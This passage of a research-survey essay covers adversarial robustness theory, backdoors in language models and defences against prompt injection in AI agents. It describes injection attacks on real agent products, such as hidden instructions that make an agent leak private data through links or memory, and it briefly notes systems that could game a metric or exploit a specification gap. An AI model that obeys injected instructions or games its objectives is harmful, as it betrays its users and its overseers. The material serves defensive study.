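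Altered inputs fool honestly trained models too, and researchers disagree about why. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, lists four possibilities: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. It proves that computation can be the obstacle. For certain tasks, a robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but finding it takes too much computation for any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most common training methods do.

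Limits on computation can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), by Sanjam Garg and colleagues, constructs a task in which inputs that fool the classifier exist but attackers can't feasibly find them. The paper doesn't show that this holds for other tasks.

Later results concern what must hold for every task. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved that every classification task they considered has at least one of a defence, a watermark for the model, or a transferable attack. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) then compared different kinds of defence. In October 2026 they revised that paper with a third author, Struss, under a new title, and proved that every learnable classification task has either a transferable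 attack or a defence.

In their game, the defender trains a model and publishes it with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, keeping only some random choices and training data private. The attacker studies both and sends inputs. The defence succeeds if, for every attacker within a certain limit on computation, either the model usually answers the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. In a transferable attack, the attacker produces inputs without seeing any model, and every defender within a certain limit on computation often gets them wrong and can't tell them from ordinary ones.

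Some tasks are easy to defend. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose income is above an unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest rejected income is $41,000 and the lowest accepted one is $41,200. The model can only be wrong about incomes between those two figures, so the defender flags all of them. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't find an unflagged mistake.

In one task with a transferable attack, each input contains a 0 or 1 that anyone can read and another that is encrypted. The correct answer is the encrypted one. In ordinary inputs the two always match, so a model can be perfectly accurate by copying the readable one. The attacker sends inputs in which they match only half the time. Nobody without the key can tell the difference, so every defender is wrong on about half of the attacker's inputs.

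The proof for tasks in general uses the same kind of table as the example with two attacks and two defences, but with a row for every attacking program below a certain size and a column for every defending program. A standard theorem about such games implies that either some random mixture of attackers does well against every defender, or some random mixture of defenders does well against every attacker. The winner has to store and run this mixture, which may need roughly as many programs as each program has steps, so the winner's budget can be the square of the loser's.

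That gap makes the theorem hard to apply. The loser may use only three or four times as much computation as training takes. If training takes a trillion (10¹²) steps, the winner could need more than 10²⁴ steps.

The guarantees can also be weak. With one choice of settings that Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give, an attack on a model that is normally wrong 1% of the time succeeds only if it makes every defender wrong at least 10% of the time. A successful defence may be wrong on up to 25% of an attacker's inputs. It also counts as successful if it flags attacks at a rate that differs from the normal rate by 0.005 percentage points, a difference that a defender could need millions of inputs to notice.

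### Answering after the attack

In their 2025 version, Gluch and Goldwasser compared detecting a bad input with mitigating it. A detector only has to recognise when the published model is about to make a mistake, while a mitigator may work out a correct answer after seeing the input. For classification, a defender who can do either can also do the other. For example, a defender who can work out the correct answer can detect a mistake by checking whether the model's answer differs.

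This comparison doesn't work for generative tasks, which have many correct answers. A difference between two summaries of an email doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. If the model learned from a million examples, the mitigator needs only about a thousand new ones, while no detector succeeds even with far more. The attack works on every model trained on the original number of examples, but it fails on models trained on slightly more.

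However, as the paper acknowledges, the defender could have collected those extra examples during training and kept them secret. So that version didn't clearly separate the benefit of moving last from the benefit of having a secret.

The 2026 version adds a task based on a very long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Each question is a snapshot of the calculation at some step, and a correct answer is a snapshot from at least the square root of that step number further on. For a snapshot from step 1,000,000, the answer has to come from step 1,001,000 or later.

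An attacker can give the published model an early snapshot, then feed each answer back in as the next question. Each correct answer is a harder question than the last, so the model eventually fails. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on and sends that. A defender who waits for the question can start from the attacker's snapshot and carry out the next thousand steps.

Each assumption in the proof has a separate job:

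| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| Some long calculations have no shortcut | Keeps the attacker from getting too far ahead for the defender to catch up |
| Anyone can check, and cheaply extend, a short proof that a snapshot is genuine | Prevents the attacker from making snapshots up |
| A form of encryption allows calculation on encrypted data | Hides which questions are hard, so the defender can't flag them, but still lets the defender answer them |
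| That encryption can also give limited access to what is inside | Lets the attacker check that the model really fails on the encrypted question |

If these assumptions hold, a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance. The defence uses no secret from training, so its advantage comes from the order of moves: a published model is fixed before the attacker chooses an input.

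The same task shows that a generative task need not have either a defence or a transferable attack when the gap in computation is less than quadratic. No fixed model withstands the attack, but the attack isn't transferable because a defender with a small budget can answer by continuing the calculation. Waiting can't produce the same result for classification, since a defender can build the extra calculation into the published flagging rule and flag any disagreement.

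Gluch and Goldwasser connect their work to AI companies' shift towards spending more computation on each answer and less on training, partly for safety. The theorem supports this shift only in principle, because it covers a task in which extra computation reliably leads to a correct answer that anyone can check. Nobody has such a check for whether a summary or a refusal is right.

### From constructed tasks to real models

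These tasks are hard because their designers put cryptography into them. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss add an encrypted bit to every input of a classification task. The bit is always 0 in ordinary use, and the correct answer is reversed when it is 1. They show that any classification task modified this way has a transferable attack. The inputs to real spam filters and image classifiers have no such bit. Attacks also transfer between real classifiers, but in experiments by Fenaux and colleagues they transferred only weakly to most defended ones.

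Carlini's objection to InstaHide was that a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in ordinary cases, and this also applies to impossibility results. A proof that some task is impossible to defend shows that no method can work for every task, but a defender only needs a method that works for their own task.

This objection is weaker for backdoors, because the attacker builds the model and can deliberately make it a hard case. It is also weaker for general-purpose language models, because they accept any text users write. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter outside a language model can reliably block harmful prompts or answers.

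Most attackers don't control the whole training process. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which is how most published backdoor attacks on language models work. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model a secret trigger, a defender with 500 such examples can train another model the same way to recognise the trigger equally well. If the trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, the victim's model can't learn it either.

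Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. Both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a cryptographically hard pattern.

The cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the random numbers or writes the parameters directly. The risk of an undetectable backdoor therefore comes mainly from whoever trains or supplies the model, not from a stranger who mislabels some of the data. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. The defender can't get these examples by reading the model, and may get the first ones only by investigating an attack that has already succeeded.

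## Can a secure system be built around a model that can be fooled?

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor can still have a clerk approve every large loan. Engineers often build dependable systems this way, out of parts they don't trust. An operating system runs programs that strangers wrote, and protects its users by controlling which files each program can open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the language model inside an AI agent like one of those programs. Designers assume that attackers can fool the model, and try to guarantee some property of the software around it.

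Suppose Maya asks an assistant to summarise today's email about a project and send the summary to her manager. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract to the stranger's address. In an ordinary agent, the model reads Maya's request, fetches the emails with a tool, reads them and then chooses which tool to use next. Maya's words and the stranger's reach the model as one stream of text, so it may follow the stranger's instruction as if Maya had written it.

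### Checking where information came from

In a secure design, the model is outside the trusted computing base, which includes the operating system, the security policy and the reference monitor. The model can only request actions, which the monitor permits or rejects.

A monitor that checks only the type of action can't help Maya. Her task requires sending email, so the monitor would have to allow every email, including one that leaks the contract. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that sandboxing, which restricts a program to certain files and connections, has the same weakness. The monitor needs to track where the contents of each email came from.

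Information-flow control records this in labels attached to the data. An integrity label shows who could have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label shows who may read it. When a program combines data, it also combines the labels. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

Microsoft researchers describe two basic policies in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). One permits an important action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The other lets information go only to people allowed to read it. Either policy would stop the contract from reaching the stranger.

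Nobody knows how to trace labels precisely through a language model. Once the model has read the stranger's message, the monitor has to treat everything the model does next as influenced by the stranger, so it blocks Maya's summary as well. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary agent, the agent completed 20% of workplace chat tasks, down from 93%.

### A plan written before anyone opens the mail

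In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suggested dividing the work between two models, so that the one that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops this idea into a working system. It would handle Maya's request as follows:

1. A planning model receives only Maya's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to her manager.
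2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to a second, quarantined model to summarise. This model has no tools and can only return an answer. If the hidden instruction fools it, the result is a bad summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its sources, including the stranger's message.
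5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy, for example to make sure that the manager may read everything that went into it.

The program contains no step that forwards a contract, and nothing in the emails can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that the system can only follow a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the system takes. For example, if Maya asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to her calendar, a stranger can trigger that step by sending one.

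This guarantee concerns which actions the system takes and where its data came from, and ordinary software can record both exactly. Because the guarantee doesn't require anyone to define a malicious instruction, it also covers hidden instructions that nobody has thought of yet.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are genuine, the interpreter works correctly, and the planning model writes a sensible program. The checks in the last step also need correct labels and a suitable policy.

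The interpreter and the plan have already had problems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how secrets can leak past CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program records that a customer is rich, changes the record if the balance is below $100,000, and sends an email if the record is unchanged. CaMeL labels the record as secret only if the program changes it. A rich customer's record therefore stays public, and the email goes out, revealing that the customer is rich. CaMeL also retries failed plans. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Outsiders can't write the plan, so they could exploit these leaks only if the plan happened to have such a structure.

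The planning model caused a different failure when Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL without its policy checks. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. An attacker who altered the file could then choose which branch ran, so the system could do almost anything while still following its plan.

### What the attacker may know

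CaMeL and similar systems don't rely on a secret design. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions are public. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which Papernot co-wrote, assumes that the attacker knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan.

Even if an attacker had an exact copy of the quarantined model and a message that fools it every time, the model would still have no way to send an email. The guarantee depends on attackers being unable to change the request, the labels, the policy or the interpreter, and reading the design alone doesn't let them do that.

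The system does have to tell Maya's request from a stranger's, so she has to log in. If it trusts her manager's emails more than other people's, it also has to detect forged senders, which mail servers can do with digital signatures. Passwords and signing keys are short and replaceable, as Kerckhoffs required. The system can therefore satisfy his principle even though attackers who know how the model works can fool it.

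### How many attacks get through, and how many tasks fail

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task's tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without protection and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

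GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of its security because the testers used a fixed set of attacks and didn't adapt them. CaMeL's results depend less on which attacks the testers tried, since rewording an attack can't add a step to a plan that already exists.

The system's structure alone is often enough to stop an attack. AgentDojo's banking section pairs each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool or a file that a normal plan for the task would never use. The policy checks matter mainly for the other 47, such as those where the task and the attack both involve sending money.

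CaMeL completes fewer tasks with these checks on. When Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with two models, it completed 67% and 71% of them with the checks off, and 37.5% with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the model choose each step as it goes, completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

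FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also lets the model choose one step at a time. It shows the model trusted data but replaces untrusted data with the name of a variable. The model can use that name in a later request, for example to send the contents to someone, without reading them. If it needs to know something about the contents before it can continue, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, it can have a quarantined model answer yes or no. A stranger can still influence the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain a hidden instruction.

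The table shows results with GPT-4o. The version of FIDES in these tests did not restrict answers to yes or no.

| System | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
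| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stop every attack in both systems, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completes 50% of tasks with the checks on, while the ordinary agent completes 42% with the same checks and 84% without them.

Better models reduce the loss in task completion. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar trend on industrial maintenance tasks, where CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

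Some of the loss will probably remain no matter how good the models become. TypeGuard, another system from 2026, completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, close to CaMeL's 7. According to Garby and colleagues, TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

A designer can make exceptions for such tasks. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, lets the planning model endorse some untrusted data in advance, for example when a user asks it to pay the bill in a file. With its checks on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's creators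 had found the same weakness and placed it outside their threat model.

RANDORI also has the proof that CaMeL lacks. Its interpreter labels every value, and Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to show that untrusted data can't affect trusted results, except by keeping the program from finishing. The theorem covers the actual program that calls the model. A plan with no endorsements will obey the policy even if an attacker controls the planning model. Each endorsement is an exception to this guarantee, so the planning model has to choose endorsements well.

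### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and related tools. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, it uses three principles. Tamper resistance means attackers can't alter the trusted computing base, and secure information flow means data doesn't go where the policy forbids. The third is to allow for human error, since people misconfigure systems and approve requests they don't understand.

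All eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles involved. Where the paper's discussion of an attack differs from its summary, the table includes the principles from both.

| Target or attack | Result | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data leaked through a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | Its files became public | Least privilege |
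| Devin, another attack | Passwords and keys leaked | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Keys leaked through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a code editor | Passwords and keys leaked | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | The attacker's commands ran on a programmer's computer | Tamper resistance |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | Later conversations went to the attacker | Tamper resistance, least privilege |
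| DeepSeek's chatbot | The attacker took over an account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use a language model | The model's output controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a web agent | Personal details reached the attacker's page | Allowing for human error |
| AI ClickFix, an attack on agents that operate a computer | A web page got the agent to run commands | Least privilege, allowing for human error |

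The attack on Copilot resembles Maya's case. An attacker sent the user a message with a hidden instruction. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, it searched for private information, encoded it and put it in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the information went to the attacker.

A plan based only on the user's request would not have included a search of other files. But a quarantined model could still have put a link in the summary that contained details from the emails it had just read. The software that displays the summary would therefore need to check links too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends such a check but describes it as incomplete, because nobody can list every safe web address.

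Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and one of the paper's authors. They are good evidence of what attackers can do to real products, but not of how often each kind of attack happens. Secure information flow is such a broad principle that nearly every successful prompt injection violates it. The other principles are more useful for deciding what to fix. For example, the attack on Amp worked because the agent could edit its own list of permitted commands. Designers can prevent this by making the file that holds the list read-only.

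### When one agent gives orders to another

A guarantee for each agent doesn't always protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. All three used CaMeL without policy checks. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and the database contained a hidden instruction.

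The coordinating agent's planning model never received the database's contents, but its program pasted the resulting summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the hidden instruction reached its planning model, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass it on. They propose sending instructions and data separately, and using software to keep data returned by tools out of the instructions. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but it lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

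### Models that have to be trusted

Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as a reference monitor, and their objection applies to any model in the trusted computing base. Processors can mark part of a computer's memory as data, and will then never run its contents as instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine a defence built on a version of this feature that works only with some probability. A defence that relies on a language model to check actions or write the policy has the same weakness, because nobody can prove that the model will always give the right answer.

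CaMeL keeps the model that reads untrusted text out of the trusted computing base, but still relies on the planning model to write a sensible plan. The planning model is safer to rely on because outsiders can't write to it directly, but it can still make mistakes, as it did when it wrote a branch for every tool.

### Instructions that an agent ought to follow

Agents often learn what to do from the material they read. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a bug report. The report depends on another one, so a helpful agent summarises both. Agents also have to follow the documentation for the tools they use. A rule against following any instruction found in data would prevent them from doing either.

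Web browsers face a similar problem because web pages load programs from other sites. A browser tracks the address each program came from and runs it with limited permissions. Agents usually lack reliable information about who wrote an instruction, and they have no dependable way to limit what it can make them do.

A fixed plan avoids the problem but rules out some tasks. Most of the CaMeL failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right actions depend on the contents of the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and workplace chat tasks.

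Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to cover everything that might appear. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. They tested 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With the planning done in advance, the system completed 31 of them on the first attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 of the tasks, but someone would still have to pick out the successful attempt.

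The longer plans also give attackers more branches to exploit. A plan for using the web usually includes closing any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the model that read the screen directed the click there, which opened the attacker's site. The click was part of the plan, so control-flow integrity did not prevent it. It is also hard to write a policy for clicks, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows. Checks that compared the screen with the page's code, or used another model for a second opinion, failed against some versions of the attack.

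### Attacks on the answer itself

A stranger who can't make Maya's assistant forward the contract can still interfere with the summary. The hidden instruction could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues note, or to report that a late project is on schedule. The assistant would then follow its plan and send the empty or false summary to the right person.

Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could also require the contents of every outgoing message to be trusted. Under that policy, Maya's assistant could no longer send her manager a summary of any email from an untrusted sender. The labels can show that the stranger's message went into the summary, but not whether the summary is accurate, because accuracy depends on what the emails mean.

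## Can the security goal itself be written down?

The accuracy of the summary of Maya's email is a question of integrity. Papernot's three tests for integrity were that developers have built the model correctly, that it does its task, and that it does nothing else. He had no exact version of them.

For a spam filter, the easiest test to state is whether it was built correctly, because engineers can compare the program with the equations it should implement and look for rounding errors. To test whether the filter does its task, they have to define spam and specify which messages are valid inputs. They also need those definitions to test that it does nothing else, because they can't identify extra behaviour without knowing what the task includes. Goldwasser and colleagues partly avoided this problem for backdoors by requiring a cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not the original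 had a backdoor. But a model can meet that requirement and still be bad at recognising spam.

Papernot also asked whether one definition could cover attacks on both training and use, and whether it could apply in every field. The security games that Villa and colleagues published in 2026 do both, but they leave "a good answer" undefined.

### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues describe every AI system, from classifiers to agents, with two main algorithms. LEARN turns data into a model, often over several rounds, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. INFER takes a prompt, some context and the model, and returns a result. When Maya's assistant writes its summary, the prompt is her request and the context includes the emails. A predicate φ, or yes-or-no test, takes the prompt, context and result and checks whether the result is correct, useful and harmless.

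The completeness game measures how well the system works without an attacker. The system learns from untampered data, and an efficient program chooses a prompt and context without seeing the model. The system is *p*-complete if its result passes φ with probability at least *p* for every such program.

In the security game, the attacker chooses the prompt and may have any combination of four powers:

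| Power | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| See the model | Read the model after a round of training |
| Black box | Send queries to the finished model before attacking |
| Inject while learning | Change the training data |
| Inject while answering | Supply the context, such as a web page or an email |

The attacker wins if the result fails φ. Systems sometimes fail without an attack, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus (1 − *p*). If *p* is 98% and an attacker makes the system fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The system is secure if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a stated limit.

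Completeness is harder to achieve than it looks, because the program that chooses the prompt may ask the same question every time. A general-purpose chatbot that nearly always gets even one question wrong therefore has a *p* close to zero, however well it answers everything else. The attacker's advantage is then close to zero too, so a system that always fails counts as perfectly secure. The security figure means little unless *p* is high.

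A further problem is that an attacker who controls the training data could win trivially, for example by teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether elephants can fly. Villa and colleagues exclude such wins with another predicate, ψ, applied to the record of the game. Whoever uses the definition must also supply ψ, and so must decide which changes to the training data make a win trivial.

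### Combining parts, and keeping secrets

Villa and colleagues prove a theorem about systems built from two models, one that proposes answers and one that accepts or rejects them. Each model is responsible for part of φ. For example, the proposer might have to be helpful, while the checker ensures that the answer is harmless. If the proposer does its part 98% of the time and the checker judges correctly 97% of the time, the whole system succeeds at least 95% of the time. Failure rates under attack add up in the same way. If an attacker can make the proposer fail 4% of the time and the checker 6%, they can make the whole system fail at most 10% of the time.

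The proof overlooks the case where the checker correctly rejects a proposal. The system then returns an empty answer, so these sums work only if φ accepts empty answers. An empty answer is reasonable when someone asks for help with a crime, but not when Maya asks for a summary. Villa and colleagues add that the checker may have to be about as complex as the proposer.

They also claim that keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. They define confidentiality with another game. The attacker chooses *n* − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. A coin toss decides which candidate the model is trained on, and the attacker examines the model and guesses which it was. The system is confidential if no attacker's chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half by more than a small number, ε.

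Suppose a classifier learns from *n* labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs. Swapping the label on one picture can change the probability of any answer by at most 2ε, or the attacker would notice. After *n* swaps, every label is reversed. A good classifier should now give the opposite answers, but the probabilities have changed by at most 2*n*ε, so the classifier's accuracy can't exceed ½ + *n*ε.

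With 10,000 pictures and an ε of one in a billion, the classifier's accuracy is at most 50.001%, barely better than a coin toss. If ε is more than one in 20,000, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't restrict accuracy. Differential privacy, with its own ε set to 1, lets an attacker guess correctly up to 73% of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful private models. Usefulness conflicts instead with the cryptographic standard of a negligible leak, as Carlini and colleagues had already found for encoded training data. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm treats the two labels as interchangeable, which isn't true of a model that has already learned what "cat" means.

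Villa and colleagues suggest making confidentiality part of φ instead. Someone would then have to say which information is confidential, and differential privacy is strong largely because it doesn't require this.

### Who supplies the predicate

In the encryption game, a computer can determine who won by comparing the attacker's guess with the coin toss. Villa and colleagues say that φ is "not implementable", and that usefulness is especially hard to define because a person has to judge it. They prove what would follow from a suitable φ, but no computer can run their game and determine who won.

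People may also disagree about φ. Villa and colleagues point out that users, developers and regulators can want different things, and that a developer could choose objectives under which "elephants can fly" is a correct answer. A proof that the system satisfies φ would still be valid.

### Issue 745

For agents, the security goal is often a policy that lists permitted actions. The developer of a phone app can choose its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose. An agent's purpose changes with every request, so something has to work out the policy from the user's words.

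Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers track their work, and an issue is a page about one bug or task. The system has to infer from this request that the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not use anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

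This policy is about as strict as the task allows, but an agent that falsely wrote "we need another month" would still obey it, because the rules control where the agent writes, not whether the comment is true.

Next, the user asks the agent to "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent now needs to read the issue but no longer needs to comment. If the old permission remains, a stranger who has hidden an instruction in the issue could get the agent to post a comment in the user's name. Even a perfect reference monitor would allow this, because the policy permits it. If the new policy is too strict, the monitor will stop the agent from opening a related issue that it needs for a good summary.

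The system could erase the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but note that the agent loses what it has learned. Erasing the context also wouldn't work for a request like "now do the same for the next one". If the system keeps the context, it has to work out the new policy while the stranger's text is still there.

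Several systems use a language model to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it. Villa and colleagues found weaknesses in three of them:

- Conseca writes a new policy for each request, using only trusted information. But it checks actions one at a time, so a planning model under an attacker's control could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.
- Progent can have a model update the policy during a task, but that model relies on tool results that an attacker may have written.
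- ControlValve's model writes its rules before the task starts. If they are too loose, the gap remains until the task ends.

Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that let software calculate how a new rule changes an agent's total permissions. This could show that the agent can still post comments after the second request. But the user would have to say whether that is acceptable, perhaps by answering an assistant's questions about gaps in the request.

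### When proof becomes cheap

AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs of research mathematics, and they can also help prove that software meets its specification. People need to trust only the proof checker, not the model that wrote the proof.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes an earlier programme, HACMS, run by the American military research agency DARPA. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for verification grew steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change that, which could make verified software much more common.

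The mathematical problems that AI has solved usually had exact statements already. Paul Erdős, for example, had posed some of them decades before AI systems helped to solve them. Nobody has a comparable statement of what a spam filter or an assistant should do, and even a simple specification can leave out a necessary requirement. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

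In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the computer scientist David Dalrymple says that proof checkers are harder for AI systems to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a system that can't cheat the checker can still exploit a gap in the specification, as in the empty-list example. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become more plentiful, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine both carefully.

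AI could help with this too, by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two versions differ. For issue 745, it might compare "may write in the comment box" with "may post one comment" and ask the user whether a second comment is acceptable. This makes it easier for people to notice the choices they still have to make.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using such proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes Seshia, who had warned in 2016 that some properties may be impossible to specify. They propose three components:

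1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The system itself can remain a mystery, since the verifier may be able to check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is none at all, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. Their examples show how much the difficulty varies:

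| System | Its goal | What someone still has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Translator of computer code | The new program does the same as the old one, without certain kinds of security flaw | Which behaviour has to match, and which flaws count |
| DNA synthesiser | It cannot make certain pathogens | The list of forbidden sequences |
| Self-driving car | It follows a ranked set of rules, with a smaller core set for unfamiliar situations | The rules and their order |
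| Household robot | It does chores without harming anyone | Harm |
| Medical adviser | It diagnoses precisely and recommends effective treatment | The right diagnosis and treatment for each patient |

For the last two, the proposal mostly restates the goal in English. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, using a chatbot that must never give harmful advice as an example. Whether advice does harm can depend on a great many facts, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

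Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a powerful system might reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by making it harder to complain. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers could instead try to learn the goal from people's choices, but the same choices can fit many goals. Someone who always takes the train might care about the cost, care about the climate or be afraid of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data often can't settle which goal is behind the choices.

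The world model can also be wrong. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on identifying threats. Andrew Dickson adds in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known about the practical limits of verification for decades, and doubts that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon.

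Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is cautious. For example, it can predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact temperature. A proof that covers every temperature below 50 degrees is then valid whatever the actual temperature is.

This works well for temperatures but less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours. If the set includes everything other drivers could do, the only provably safe car may be one that stays parked. If the set is smaller, someone has to justify what it leaves out. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be precise enough to be useful. Another commenter asks how anyone would specify that an AI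 system must not exploit human psychology.

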